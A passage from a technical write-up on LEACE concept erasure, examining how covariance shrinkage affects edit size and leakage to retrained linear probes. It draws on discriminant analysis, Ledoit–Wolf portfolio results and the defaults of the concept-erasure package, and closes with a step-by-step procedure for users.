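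These losses measure harm to the model on new text. The experiment included no newly trained attacker, so they do not show how much part-of-speech information one could recover from that text. The comparison also tests whitening itself rather than the quality of the covariance estimate, because an estimate fit on this many tokens has little sampling error for shrinkage to correct.

### No direct comparison with and without shrinkage

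None of these papers reports how LEACE performs with and without shrinkage as the fitting sample grows. Jin and colleagues come closest. They implemented LEACE with both the ordinary sample covariance and the OAS estimate, but their curves for new attackers cover only OAS. They also recorded how far their edits moved the representations but did not report the distances. Their results therefore do not show whether shrinkage changed the attacker's AUROC or the edit size.

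They do report a similar comparison for an iterative eraser on 100DOH. After one direction was removed, the AUROC was 0.587 with the unshrunk covariance and 0.586 with OAS. This similarity is weak evidence because the two attackers' penalties were chosen differently. Both attackers also appear to have been trained on the images used to fit the eraser, which would pull both values towards chance. The AUROC was 0.827 when the eraser used no covariance and projected out the probe's own weights. Unlike LEACE, this eraser uses the covariance to choose which direction to remove, so the comparison cannot answer the question for LEACE.

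Comparing LEACE with SPLINCE gives better evidence, since SPLINCE changes only the reading vector, as shrinkage does. When He and colleagues tested both erasers on new patients, the AUROC of retrained linear models differed by at most 0.003 between them. This is close to the zero difference that the theorem of Holstege and colleagues implies for unregularized models. Shrinkage is therefore unlikely to have a noticeable effect on an attacker who retrains a linear model.

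The dimension ratios show why the existing experiments provide so little evidence about edit size. The sample sizes for He and colleagues follow from their data splits. The language-model row uses 4,096 dimensions as an example because the experiment covered models of several widths.

| Experiment | Dimensions | Fitting samples | γ | Shrinkage | New attacker on separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
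| Jin and colleagues, synthetic | 1,024 | 100–8,000 | 10.2–0.13 | Mean Projection, no covariance | Yes |
| Jin and colleagues, 100DOH | 1,024 | 100–6,000 | 10.2–0.17 | OAS | Yes |
| Jin and colleagues, TouchMoment | 1,024 | 100–4,000 | 10.2–0.26 | OAS | Yes |
| He and colleagues, faces | 768 | About 93,200 | 0.008 | None described | Yes |
| He and colleagues, radiographs | 768 | About 11,100 | 0.07 | None described | Yes |
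| *LEACE*, biographies | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown | None described | None described |
| *LEACE*, language models | 4,096 | 4.2 million tokens | 0.001 | None described | No attacker |
| Holstege and colleagues, professions | 4,096 | 2,409 | 1.7 | None described | No attacker |

At the ratios used by He and colleagues, sampling error in the covariance would enlarge the within-class edit by about 1 per cent for faces and 7 per cent for radiographs. This inflation peaks near γ = 1, and the experiments with new attackers that reach that range used either OAS or no covariance. Holstege and colleagues worked at γ = 1.7 with a frozen readout but did not vary the sample size or compare covariance estimates.

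The synthetic data of Jin and colleagues would make a good direct test because theory predicts specific values. LEACE with the ordinary sample covariance should enlarge the within-class edit on new data by a factor of about 43 with 1,000 fitting points, 2 with 2,000, and 1.3 with 4,000. OAS should remove nearly all of this excess, since the true covariance is the identity. The best AUROC available to a linear attacker should be the same with either covariance estimate and fall steadily as the fitting sample grows.

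Such a test would have to measure the edit on held-out points and include a frozen readout that depends on the removed direction, where all the added noise lies.

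## Evidence from discriminant analysis and portfolio selection

No published experiment compares LEACE with and without shrinkage on new data, but researchers in discriminant analysis and portfolio selection have long compared covariance estimates for the same kind of calculation. To build a linear classifier or a low-risk portfolio, they multiply an estimated vector by the inverse of an estimated covariance matrix. LEACE computes its reading vector in the same way.

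### One vector in three fields

Fisher's linear discriminant classifies an input x by comparing the score δ̂ᵀŜ⁻¹x with a threshold, where Ŝ is the sample within-class covariance. Its weights are proportional to LEACE's reading vector because the within-class and total covariances give the same direction. Replacing Ŝ with Ŝ + λI gives *regularized discriminant analysis*, whose weights are the reading vector of a ridge eraser. In *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, Dobriban and Wager credit this method to Serdobolskii (1983) and Friedman (1989).

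The investor starts with a vector m of expected returns and a covariance matrix Σ of returns. Among all portfolios w with expected return wᵀm = b, the one with the lowest variance is

w = b Σ⁻¹m / (mᵀΣ⁻¹m).

Setting m = δ̂ and b = 1 gives the scaled reading vector a, which satisfies aᵀδ̂ = 1.

In their 2017 paper on portfolios, Ledoit and Wolf set b to the length of m and judge a covariance estimate M by the variance of the resulting portfolio on future returns:

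L = ‖m‖² · (mᵀM⁻¹ΣM⁻¹m) / (mᵀM⁻¹m)².

Replacing m with δ̂ and Σ with the true within-class covariance S turns this expression into ‖δ̂‖²aᵀSa, which equals the within-class part of the edit on new data, so a covariance estimate that lowers one also lowers the other. Ledoit and Wolf point out that engineers minimize the same expression when they combine signals from several antennas, as do climate scientists when they look for the pattern of human influence in temperature records.

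| Eraser | Classifier | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Removed direction δ̂ | Estimated difference between class means | Expected returns |
| Reading vector | Weights | Amount held of each asset |
| Mean Projection | Weights equal to the mean difference | Holdings proportional to expected returns |
| Within-class edit on new data | One part of the error rate | Variance of future returns |

A classifier's error rate also depends on a second quantity. Let f = aᵀδ, which earlier measured the fraction of the mean difference that erasure removes for a frozen readout. The classifier's scores put the true class means f apart and have within-class variance aᵀSa, so its squared separation is

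f² / (aᵀSa) = f²‖δ̂‖² / (within-class edit).

For a given δ̂, a more accurate classifier therefore corresponds to an eraser that makes a smaller within-class edit, removes more of the gap measured by a frozen readout, or both. Leakage to a retrained probe does not appear in this equation because it depends only on the angle between δ̂ and δ.

### Two costs in one error rate

Dobriban and Wager derive the limiting error of Fisher's discriminant when d and n grow at a fixed ratio γ below 1. For balanced Gaussian classes, their result amounts to a separation of

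Δ · [Δ/√(Δ² + 4γ)] · √(1−γ),

measured in within-class standard deviations. The factor in brackets is the cost of estimating the class means, and √(1−γ) is the cost of estimating the covariance. The second factor agrees with the inflation of the edit derived earlier: sampling error leaves f almost unchanged and multiplies the within-class variance by 1/(1−γ), so the separation falls by the square root of that factor.

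Errors in the estimated means and covariance both reduce a classifier's accuracy, so a high error rate in discriminant analysis does not by itself show that the covariance estimate is at fault. In an eraser, error in the means causes leakage, while error in the covariance enlarges the edit.

Bickel and Levina (2004) give the best-known result on the failure of Fisher's discriminant in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*. They compare the discriminant with a classifier that ignores all correlations between variables, and prove that this simpler rule does much better under broad conditions when the number of variables grows faster than the number of observations. Fisher's discriminant can then be no better than guessing, even with a pseudoinverse in place of the sample covariance's missing inverse. The simpler rule's weights are the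 reading vector obtained by shrinking the covariance fully to its diagonal.

Bickel and Levina's result is good evidence that using poorly estimated correlations can be worse than ignoring them. However, *A Direct Approach to Sparse Discriminant Analysis in Ultra-high Dimensions* warns that a better estimate of the inverse covariance does not necessarily give a better classifier. One reason, shown by the formula above, is that errors in the estimated means also reduce accuracy. With one sample per dimension and Δ = 1, a classifier using the exact covariance but estimated means would be right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for one using the exact means as well.

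Ignoring strong correlations can also reduce separation between classes. Dobriban and Wager consider a sequence of variables in which those k steps apart have correlation ρᵏ. Bickel and Levina's results imply that, when the means are known, a rule that ignores correlations achieves at least (1−ρ²)/(1+ρ²) of the best possible separation. This bound is 60 per cent at ρ = 0.5 and 10 per cent at ρ = 0.9. Because all the variances in this model are equal, the rule uses the same reading vector as Mean Projection. At ρ = 0.9, Mean Projection's within-class edit could therefore be up to 91 times the smallest possible one.

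### A ridge that repairs the classifier but not the leakage

Dobriban and Wager simulated this model with 500 variables and 500 training points. Fisher's discriminant did poorly without regularization, as expected at γ = 1, but a small ridge made it work well when ρ was large. A standard bound from learning theory would have suggested a large ridge. Their exact formula matched the simulated errors closely even at this moderate sample size.

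The same formula lets us compare the classifier with the corresponding eraser. The table assumes ρ = 0.9 and a mean difference that gives the ideal classifier 99.9 per cent accuracy. It lists the reading vector's accuracy as a classifier on unedited data, the within-class edit as a multiple of its value with the true covariance, and the accuracy of the best probe retrained after erasure.

| Covariance used | Accuracy as a classifier | Within-class edit, new data | Best retrained probe |
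|---|---|---|---|
| Sample, no ridge | 50% | Diverges | 83% |
| Sample, λ = 0.01 | 97% | 2.5 | 83% |
| Sample, λ = 0.1 | 98% | 1.7 | 83% |
| Sample, λ = 1 | 93% | 2.9 | 83% |
| Identity (Mean Projection) | 62% | 28 | 83% |
| True covariance | 99.8% | 1 | 83% |

A ridge of one tenth of the typical variance makes a useless classifier nearly ideal and brings the edit close to its proper size. The attacker's accuracy stays at 83 per cent because the eraser removes the same δ̂ in every row.

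The first two columns also suggest a way to tune λ. A user can score held-out labelled points with the reading vector and choose the λ that best separates the classes, as one would for an ordinary classifier. In this example, the separation is largest at λ ≈ 0.08, and the within-class edit is smallest at λ ≈ 0.1. Unlike the total edit, class separation does not favour erasers that remove less of the concept, because f² is in its numerator.

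Rules for λ from ridge regression are less reliable here. In the regression model that Dobriban and Wager study, the best λ is γ divided by the signal strength, so it tends to zero as the signal grows. For the discriminant, the best λ tends to a positive value that depends on the covariance eigenvalues. In their example with ρ = 0.9, it rises with signal strength. A user who followed the regression rule and reduced the ridge for a strong concept could therefore regularize too little.

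The ratio of a covariance matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest does not determine how well regularized discriminant analysis works. Dobriban and Wager compare two covariance matrices with similar ratios, adjusting the class means so that the ideal classifier errs 1 per cent of the time in both cases. The regularized classifier performs far worse on one than on the other. Two network layers whose covariance matrices have similar ratios could likewise need different amounts of regularization.

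### Minimum-variance portfolios of stocks

Ledoit and Wolf ran a large test on daily returns of American stocks from 1972 to 2011. In each of 480 months, they chose between 30 and 500 stocks at random from the 500 largest, estimated the covariance from the previous 250 trading days, and held the resulting portfolio for 21 days.

Their main test minimizes the variance and requires only that the holdings add up to 1, so a vector of ones replaces δ̂. Dividing the money equally among the stocks corresponds to Mean Projection, because that is the solution when the identity matrix replaces the covariance. The table gives the standard deviation of returns on the days after each fit, in per cent per year.

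| Stocks | γ | Equal holdings | Sample covariance | Linear shrinkage | Nonlinear shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.12 | 20.05 | 14.21 | 14.16 | 14.08 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 19.78 | 13.15 | 12.75 | 12.68 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 19.34 | 13.11 | 11.79 | 11.52 |
| 250 | 1 | 18.95 | 3,543 | 10.91 | 10.34 |
| 500 | 2 | 18.95 | No inverse | 10.20 | 9.65 |

Edit size corresponds to the variance, so the relevant figures are the squares of these numbers. With 100 stocks, linear shrinkage lowers the variance by 19 per cent compared with the sample covariance, and nonlinear shrinkage by 23 per cent. With 30 stocks, the gains are below 2 per cent. Nonlinear shrinkage improves on linear shrinkage by about 1 per cent for the two smallest portfolios and 10 per cent for the two largest.

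The sample covariance fails badly at γ = 1. When Ledoit and Wolf doubled the estimation window to 500 days, the standard deviation fell to 11.83 for 250 stocks but was 8,551 for 500 stocks. The peak therefore moved with the point where n = d, as the theory predicts. Linear shrinkage removed the peak in both cases.

The factor 1/(1−γ) matches the measured variance less closely away from the peak. For 100 stocks, doubling the window lowers γ from 0.4 to 0.2, which should reduce the variance by 25 per cent, but the measured reduction was 17 per cent. Covariances between stocks change over time, so the older returns probably helped less than new independent samples would have.

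Most stocks rise and fall with the market, so the covariance matrix of their returns has one dominant eigenvalue. Ledoit and Wolf explain that linear shrinkage pulls this eigenvalue down too far and raises the smallest ones too little. Erasers that use linear shrinkage should have the same problem when a few dimensions of the representation are very large, because the eigenvalues then follow a similar pattern. Nonlinear shrinkage may be worth its extra complexity for such representations.

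Estimating the inverse covariance matrix directly produced slightly worse portfolios. With 500 stocks, nonlinear shrinkage designed for the inverse gave a portfolio standard deviation of 9.75, compared with 9.65 for the version designed for the covariance matrix itself. Ledoit and Wolf's theory predicts this, because the Frobenius-optimal eigenvalues described earlier also minimize L. This weakens the case for using an inverse-based criterion in an eraser.

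Shrinkage also made the holdings less extreme. For 100 stocks, the largest holding averaged 18 per cent of the portfolio with the sample covariance, 10 per cent with linear shrinkage and 8 per cent with nonlinear shrinkage. For 500 stocks, Ledoit and Wolf also measured turnover, or how much the holdings changed from one month to the next, which was 3.81 with linear shrinkage and 2.39 with nonlinear shrinkage. Shrinkage should make a reading vector steadier in the same way, so that two erasers fitted on different samples move a given input by more similar amounts, though still along different estimates of δ.

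The advantage of shrinkage disappeared when Ledoit and Wolf prohibited negative holdings. With 100 stocks, the standard deviation was 12.04 for the sample covariance, 12.14 for linear shrinkage and 12.17 for nonlinear shrinkage. Earlier work they cite explains this by showing that the prohibition itself acts like shrinkage. The entries of an eraser's reading vector can have either sign, so the unrestricted results are the relevant ones for erasers.

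Prior knowledge of the covariance helped more than the choice between linear and nonlinear shrinkage. Ledoit and Wolf fitted a simple model F in which a single market factor causes all correlations. They whitened the returns with F, applied nonlinear shrinkage to the result to get a matrix C, and then undid the whitening:

M = F^{1/2} C F^{1/2}.

For 500 stocks, this lowered the standard deviation from 9.65 to 8.61, a 20 per cent reduction in variance. An eraser could use the same construction, with F estimated from a large collection of inputs to the same layer. M is positive-definite, so the class means of the fitting sample would remain exactly equal. If F came from unlabelled inputs, it would need a correction for the differences between classes, for the reasons given earlier.

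When Ledoit and Wolf capped extreme stock returns before estimating the covariance, but not when measuring the result, the portfolio standard deviation for 100 stocks rose from 13.11 to 13.86 with the sample covariance and from 11.52 to 11.95 with nonlinear shrinkage. Representations also often contain extreme values, and an eraser fitted on capped data would still have to handle them uncapped. Whether capping would harm an eraser as much depends on how those extreme inputs vary.

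### Where the analogy stops

The portfolio test leaves out the error that causes leakage, because the vector of ones is known exactly while δ̂ is estimated. In the more general problem, Ledoit and Wolf take the investor's expected returns as given. An investor with wrong expectations can still hold a low-variance portfolio but earn less than expected. Similarly, an eraser with a wrong δ̂ can make a small, stable edit that leaves much of the concept detectable by a new probe.

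Their optimality proof assumes that m has no preferred orientation, which may not hold for a concept. The vector of ones violates this assumption because it lies close to the direction in which the whole market moves, yet nonlinear shrinkage still did better than linear shrinkage. This result is encouraging, but it covers only a vector close to a high-variance direction.

Dobriban and Wager instead draw the mean difference between classes at random, with the same expected size in every coordinate. The squared separation along an eigenvector of S is the squared mean difference along it divided by the variance, so most of the separation lies in low-variance directions. This explains why Mean Projection does so badly in the table above. The best λ from their model is a poor default for an eraser because the concept being erased may lie mainly in high-variance directions.

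Both theories also require the true eigenvalues to stay within fixed bounds as the dimension grows. In the example with ρ = 0.9, the largest eigenvalue is about 360 times the smallest. For the video-model features of Jin and colleagues, the ratio of the largest to the smallest sample eigenvalue was at least 91,000. Formulas for large d and n may be less accurate when a few directions dominate this much.

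Another difference is that tokens in a run are dependent, while the theory behind these results treats training points as independent. Ledoit and Wolf leave dependence over time to future work. The extension by Burda and Jarosz covers runs of tokens only approximately, because some coordinates may track the topic of a whole page and others a single word.

The gains would also be smaller when measured on the whole edit. An investor's only objective is to reduce variance, but an eraser's edit also includes a between-class part needed to remove the concept. Suppose shrinkage lowered the within-class part by 19 per cent at γ = 0.4, as it lowered the variance for 100 stocks, and left f unchanged. For balanced classes, the whole edit would shrink by about 18 per cent for a weak concept (Δ = 1) but only 6 per cent for a strong one (Δ = 4).

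With large samples, shrinkage can do little to reduce the within-class edit. Ledoit and Wolf cite simulations in which nonlinear shrinkage cut the error of the sample covariance matrix by up to 90 per cent with ten samples per dimension, and by up to 60 per cent with a hundred. But sampling error inflates the within-class edit by at most 10 per cent in the first case and 1 per cent in the second, so shrinkage could reduce the edit by no more than that.

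## How released software regularizes the covariance

Most people who apply LEACE call a library, so the library's settings determine how their covariance is estimated. EleutherAI's implementation is the Python package concept-erasure. According to a March 2025 record on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the repository was created on 6 May 2023 and last changed on 27 January 2025. The record shows five tagged versions and no changelog, so finding out when a setting changed requires comparing the code across versions.

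### How the package stores its estimates

Version 0.2.4, documented on PyPI's *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)* page, has two main classes. `LeaceFitter` collects the covariance and cross-covariance, and `LeaceEraser` applies the finished map. In the first release on PyPI, 0.0.1, a single class, `ConceptEraser`, did both jobs.

The fitter accepts data in batches and computes the eraser only when the user asks for it. Batching need not cost any accuracy. Suppose the fitter has seen n points with mean m, and C is the sum of the outer products of their deviations from m. A new batch of n_b points with mean m_b and sum C_b changes the total to

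C + C_b + [n·n_b/(n + n_b)] (m_b − m)(m_b − m)ᵀ,

which, apart from rounding, is what a single pass over all the data would give. The covariance matrix takes up d² numbers, or about 67 megabytes for 4,096 dimensions in single precision.

These totals restrict the choice of shrinkage formula. The Ledoit–Wolf weight needs the sum of ‖xₖ − μ̂‖⁴ over individual points, which the covariance matrix does not contain. A second pass over the data could compute it. Oracle Approximating Shrinkage (OAS) and the formula of Bodnar and colleagues need only the covariance matrix and n, so they suit a fitter that discards each batch, but they do not account for the extra sampling error that arises when some inputs have representations with much larger norms than others.

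### Identifying the shrinkage formula

The choice of formula appears to date from June 2023, in issue 261 of elk, another EleutherAI repository. The code discussed there seems to have first used Chen and colleagues' modified Ledoit–Wolf weight, which is easily confused with OAS because both come from the same paper. The maintainer then seems to have switched to Bodnar and colleagues' formula.

For most data the switch would matter little. Let D = tr(Σ̂)²/tr(Σ̂²), which equals d when all the eigenvalues are equal and falls towards 1 when one of them dominates. In large samples, the weight of Bodnar and colleagues is

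α = D / [n(1 − D/d)],

and both weights from Chen and colleagues are about 1 + 1/D times as large. Even in the earlier example with ten very large dimensions, where D is about 10, the difference is only 10 per cent.

The README for version 0.2.4 does not mention shrinkage or its default. Running `help(LeaceFitter)` in Python lists the installed version's options, and a small test shows what the code does. Pairing each of the eight points in the worked example with the third coordinates 2, −2, 0 and 0 gives 32 points in three dimensions, with a variance of 2 in every coordinate. An eraser fitted to these points maps (2, 2, 0) to a point whose first coordinate is 1 − α.

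| Formula for the weight | α | First coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 0 | 1.000 |
| Ledoit–Wolf | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| Bodnar and colleagues | 0.563 | 0.438 |
| OAS | 0.629 | 0.371 |
| Modified Ledoit–Wolf | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| Full shrinkage (Mean Projection) | 1 | 0 |

Code that uses n − 1 in place of n in these formulas gives results about 0.02 lower.

### Settings that can break exact guardedness

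*LEACE* shows that an affine eraser guards the concept only if its matrix maps every column of the cross-covariance to zero, so each setting can be judged by whether the resulting matrix does this.

| Setting | What it changes | Can it break guardedness on the fitting sample? |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | The reading vector | No, if the same positive-definite matrix whitens and unwhitens |
| Eigenvalue cutoff in the pseudoinverse | Which directions take part in whitening | Yes, if it discards nonzero eigenvalues |
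| Singular-value tolerance | Which concept directions the eraser removes | Yes |
| Limit on total variance | How far the eraser moves towards an orthogonal projection | No, if that projection also removes δ̂ |

**The eigenvalue cutoff** depends on numerical precision. A common default discards eigenvalues smaller than d times the machine precision times the largest eigenvalue. For 1,024 dimensions in single precision, this threshold is 1/8,192 of the largest eigenvalue. The smallest positive eigenvalue in one of Jin and colleagues' feature sets was 1/91,000 of the largest, so this cutoff would discard real variation and could leave part of the mean difference in place. In double precision, the threshold is lower by a factor of about 500 million. The package's README example uses double precision, but model activations are usually in single or half precision. Shrinkage also keeps the cutoff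 from discarding real variation if it lifts every eigenvalue above the threshold.

**The singular-value tolerance** applies to the whitened cross-covariance. For a binary concept with labels 0 and 1, this has a single singular value,

√(p(1−p)) · ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the label and the score of a least-squares probe. If the value falls below the tolerance, the eraser removes nothing. Suppose the tolerance is an absolute 0.01 and the sample is large. A concept with Δ = 4 has a singular value of 0.037 if one example in a hundred belongs to class 1, but 0.004 if one in a thousand does. The eraser would then leave the rarer concept untouched, although a linear classifier could identify it with 98 per cent accuracy on a balanced test set. Multiplying the labels by 100 avoids the problem, because it multiplies the singular value by 100 without changing the direction to remove.

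**The limit on total variance** is the remedy for growing representations in the appendix to *LEACE*. On the fitting sample, it should almost never have anything to correct. LEACE's edit is uncorrelated with the erased representation there, so erasure lowers the total variance by exactly the edit size. In the eight-point example, the total falls from 4 to 2.5. A ridge does not change this conclusion for a binary concept. With N = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹, erasure changes the total variance by

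2λ − ‖δ̂‖²/(δ̂ᵀNδ̂) − λ‖δ̂‖²(δ̂ᵀN²δ̂)/(δ̂ᵀNδ̂)².

Each of the two subtracted terms is at least λ, so the change cannot be positive. The growth Belrose and colleagues saw therefore probably came from rounding or from inputs whose distribution had shifted since the fit.

For the same reason, a limit computed from the fitting sample cannot detect the noise that appears on new data near n = d.

If the limit takes effect, the orthogonal projection must remove δ̂ itself. If the code projects out the whitened direction Σ̂^{-1/2}δ̂ instead, the fitted class means would still differ.

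A user can check all four settings the same way, by erasing the fitting sample and comparing its class means, measured in within-class standard deviations. The means should agree up to rounding. The README example does this indirectly, by training logistic regression on the 2,048 erased fitting points in 128 dimensions and confirming that every weight is below 0.0001. For Gaussian classes with Δ = 4, an eraser that passes this test could still let an attacker classify new data with 60 per cent accuracy.

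### Reproducing the published results

The formula in *LEACE* whitens with the pseudoinverse of the covariance matrix's square root, without shrinkage. The paper appeared in the same month as the elk issue, so its experiments may have used different code from later releases. Anyone who reruns them with a current release should record whether shrinkage is on.

Shrinkage should make almost no difference in the language-model experiments. With 4.2 million tokens and D = 100, Bodnar and colleagues' shrinkage weight would be about 0.00002, which affects only directions whose variance is a tiny fraction of the average. Numerical precision could matter more, because a single-precision cutoff would discard directions with much larger variances than these. The effect of shrinkage on the biography experiment depends on how many biographies Belrose and colleagues used to fit the eraser.

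### Other implementations

*Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) describes a related eraser and writes out its regularization in full. The paper studies medical models that receive both a raw input, such as an X-ray video of the heart's arteries, and an expert's summary of it. Its method, SCCR, removes the directions in the raw embedding that correlate most strongly with the expert embedding, to test whether what remains still improves predictions.

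Tello Ayala and colleagues compute an OAS weight for each embedding, convert it to the equivalent ridge, and leave the cross-covariance unshrunk. They whiten with a Cholesky factor instead of a symmetric square root, but this doesn't change the eraser because they use the same factor to undo the whitening.

SCCR also whitens the expert embedding, so its singular values are correlations between 0 and 1. If a binary label replaced the expert embedding, whitening it would remove the factor √(p(1−p)), but the correlation would still be lower for a rarer class. For Δ = 4, it is 0.37 when one example in a hundred belongs to class 1 and 0.13 when one in a thousand does. SCCR removes only directions whose correlation reaches a threshold τ. It is not meant to provide linear guardedness, since weaker associations may carry useful information. If τ were low enough to remove every correlated direction,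 the map would be LEACE with a ridge.

The ridge lowers the measured correlations, especially in directions with little variance. In one of Tello Ayala and colleagues' examples, the four coordinates have variances of 2, 1, 0.01 and 0.02. OAS would give a ridge of about 0.003 for 1,000 samples and 0.055 for a batch of 64. If the coordinate with variance 0.01 had a true correlation of 0.9 between the two embeddings, its regularized correlation would be about 0.68 with 1,000 samples and 0.14 with the batch of 64. At τ = 0.5, the method would remove the coordinate with 1,000 samples but keep it with the smaller batch. Tello Ayala and colleagues train with small batches but compute the final map from the whole training set, and they recommend choosing τ from correlations at that larger scale.

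Other software inherits the defaults of concept-erasure. The detoxai library, which edits trained networks to reduce bias, calls `LeaceEraser.fit` with no options. By default, detoxai uses at most 15,000 examples and flattens each layer's output into one long vector. A convolutional layer with 512 channels on a 7 × 7 grid has 25,088 dimensions, so γ would be at least 1.67. With balanced classes and Δ = 4, a linear attacker could then reach 86 per cent accuracy after erasure, with or without shrinkage. The later layers of the edited network stay fixed, so they would also be exposed to any extra noise from a poor covariance estimate.

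Users who want control over the covariance estimate can compute it separately, for example with the Ledoit–Wolf or OAS estimator in scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library. To build an eraser with either estimator, they subtract each class's mean from its fitting points, estimate a covariance matrix M from the centered points, and use M⁻¹δ̂ as the reading vector.

An example in scikit-learn's documentation compares these two weights with one chosen by cross-validation, scoring each by the likelihood of unseen data. For a Gaussian model, the negative log-likelihood per point is, up to a constant,

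½[log det M + tr(M⁻¹Σ_new)],

where Σ_new is the covariance of the unseen points around the fitted mean. Unlike Frobenius loss, this score rises sharply when M underestimates a small variance. Likelihood is therefore a better criterion for an eraser, but it does not account for where the concept lies.

### A procedure for users

1. **Compute the sample ratios.** Find γ = d/n, count the fitting examples in each class, and calculate ν = d(1/n₁ + 1/n₀). With 768 dimensions and 2,000 examples, 400 of them in class 1, γ is 0.38 and ν is 2.4. Sampling error would then enlarge the within-class edit by about 62 per cent, most of which regularization might remove. The best linear attacker's AUROC would be 0.85 for a concept with Δ = 4. If many examples come from the same document or person, both problems will be worse than these figures suggest.

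2. **Fit in double precision and check the algebra.** Record the package version and all settings, including defaults. Confirm that the class means of the erased fitting sample agree.

3. **Choose the regularization strength on new data.** Try a range of λ from zero to well above the median variance, and include the value from a shrinkage formula. If the recipient will retrain a model, choose the λ with the smallest held-out within-class edit. If a fixed model will read the output, use that model's loss on its own task, and also measure how far apart its scores for the two classes remain. A low loss alone could mean that the eraser has removed less of the concept.

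4. **Test leakage with a fresh attacker.** Train an unregularized linear probe on examples that played no part in fitting or tuning the eraser, and score it on another separate set. Keep each person or document within one set. Repeat with more training examples for the attacker. If its AUROC is still rising, an attacker with more labels will do better than the test suggests. When leakage is too high, collect more labels, especially from the rarer class, because a different λ will not help.

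5. **Report edit size and leakage together.** Give the held-out edit size or downstream loss beside the attacker's AUROC. Include γ, the class counts, the size of the attacker's training set, and λ as a multiple of the median variance, along with any rescaling of the coordinates before the fit.
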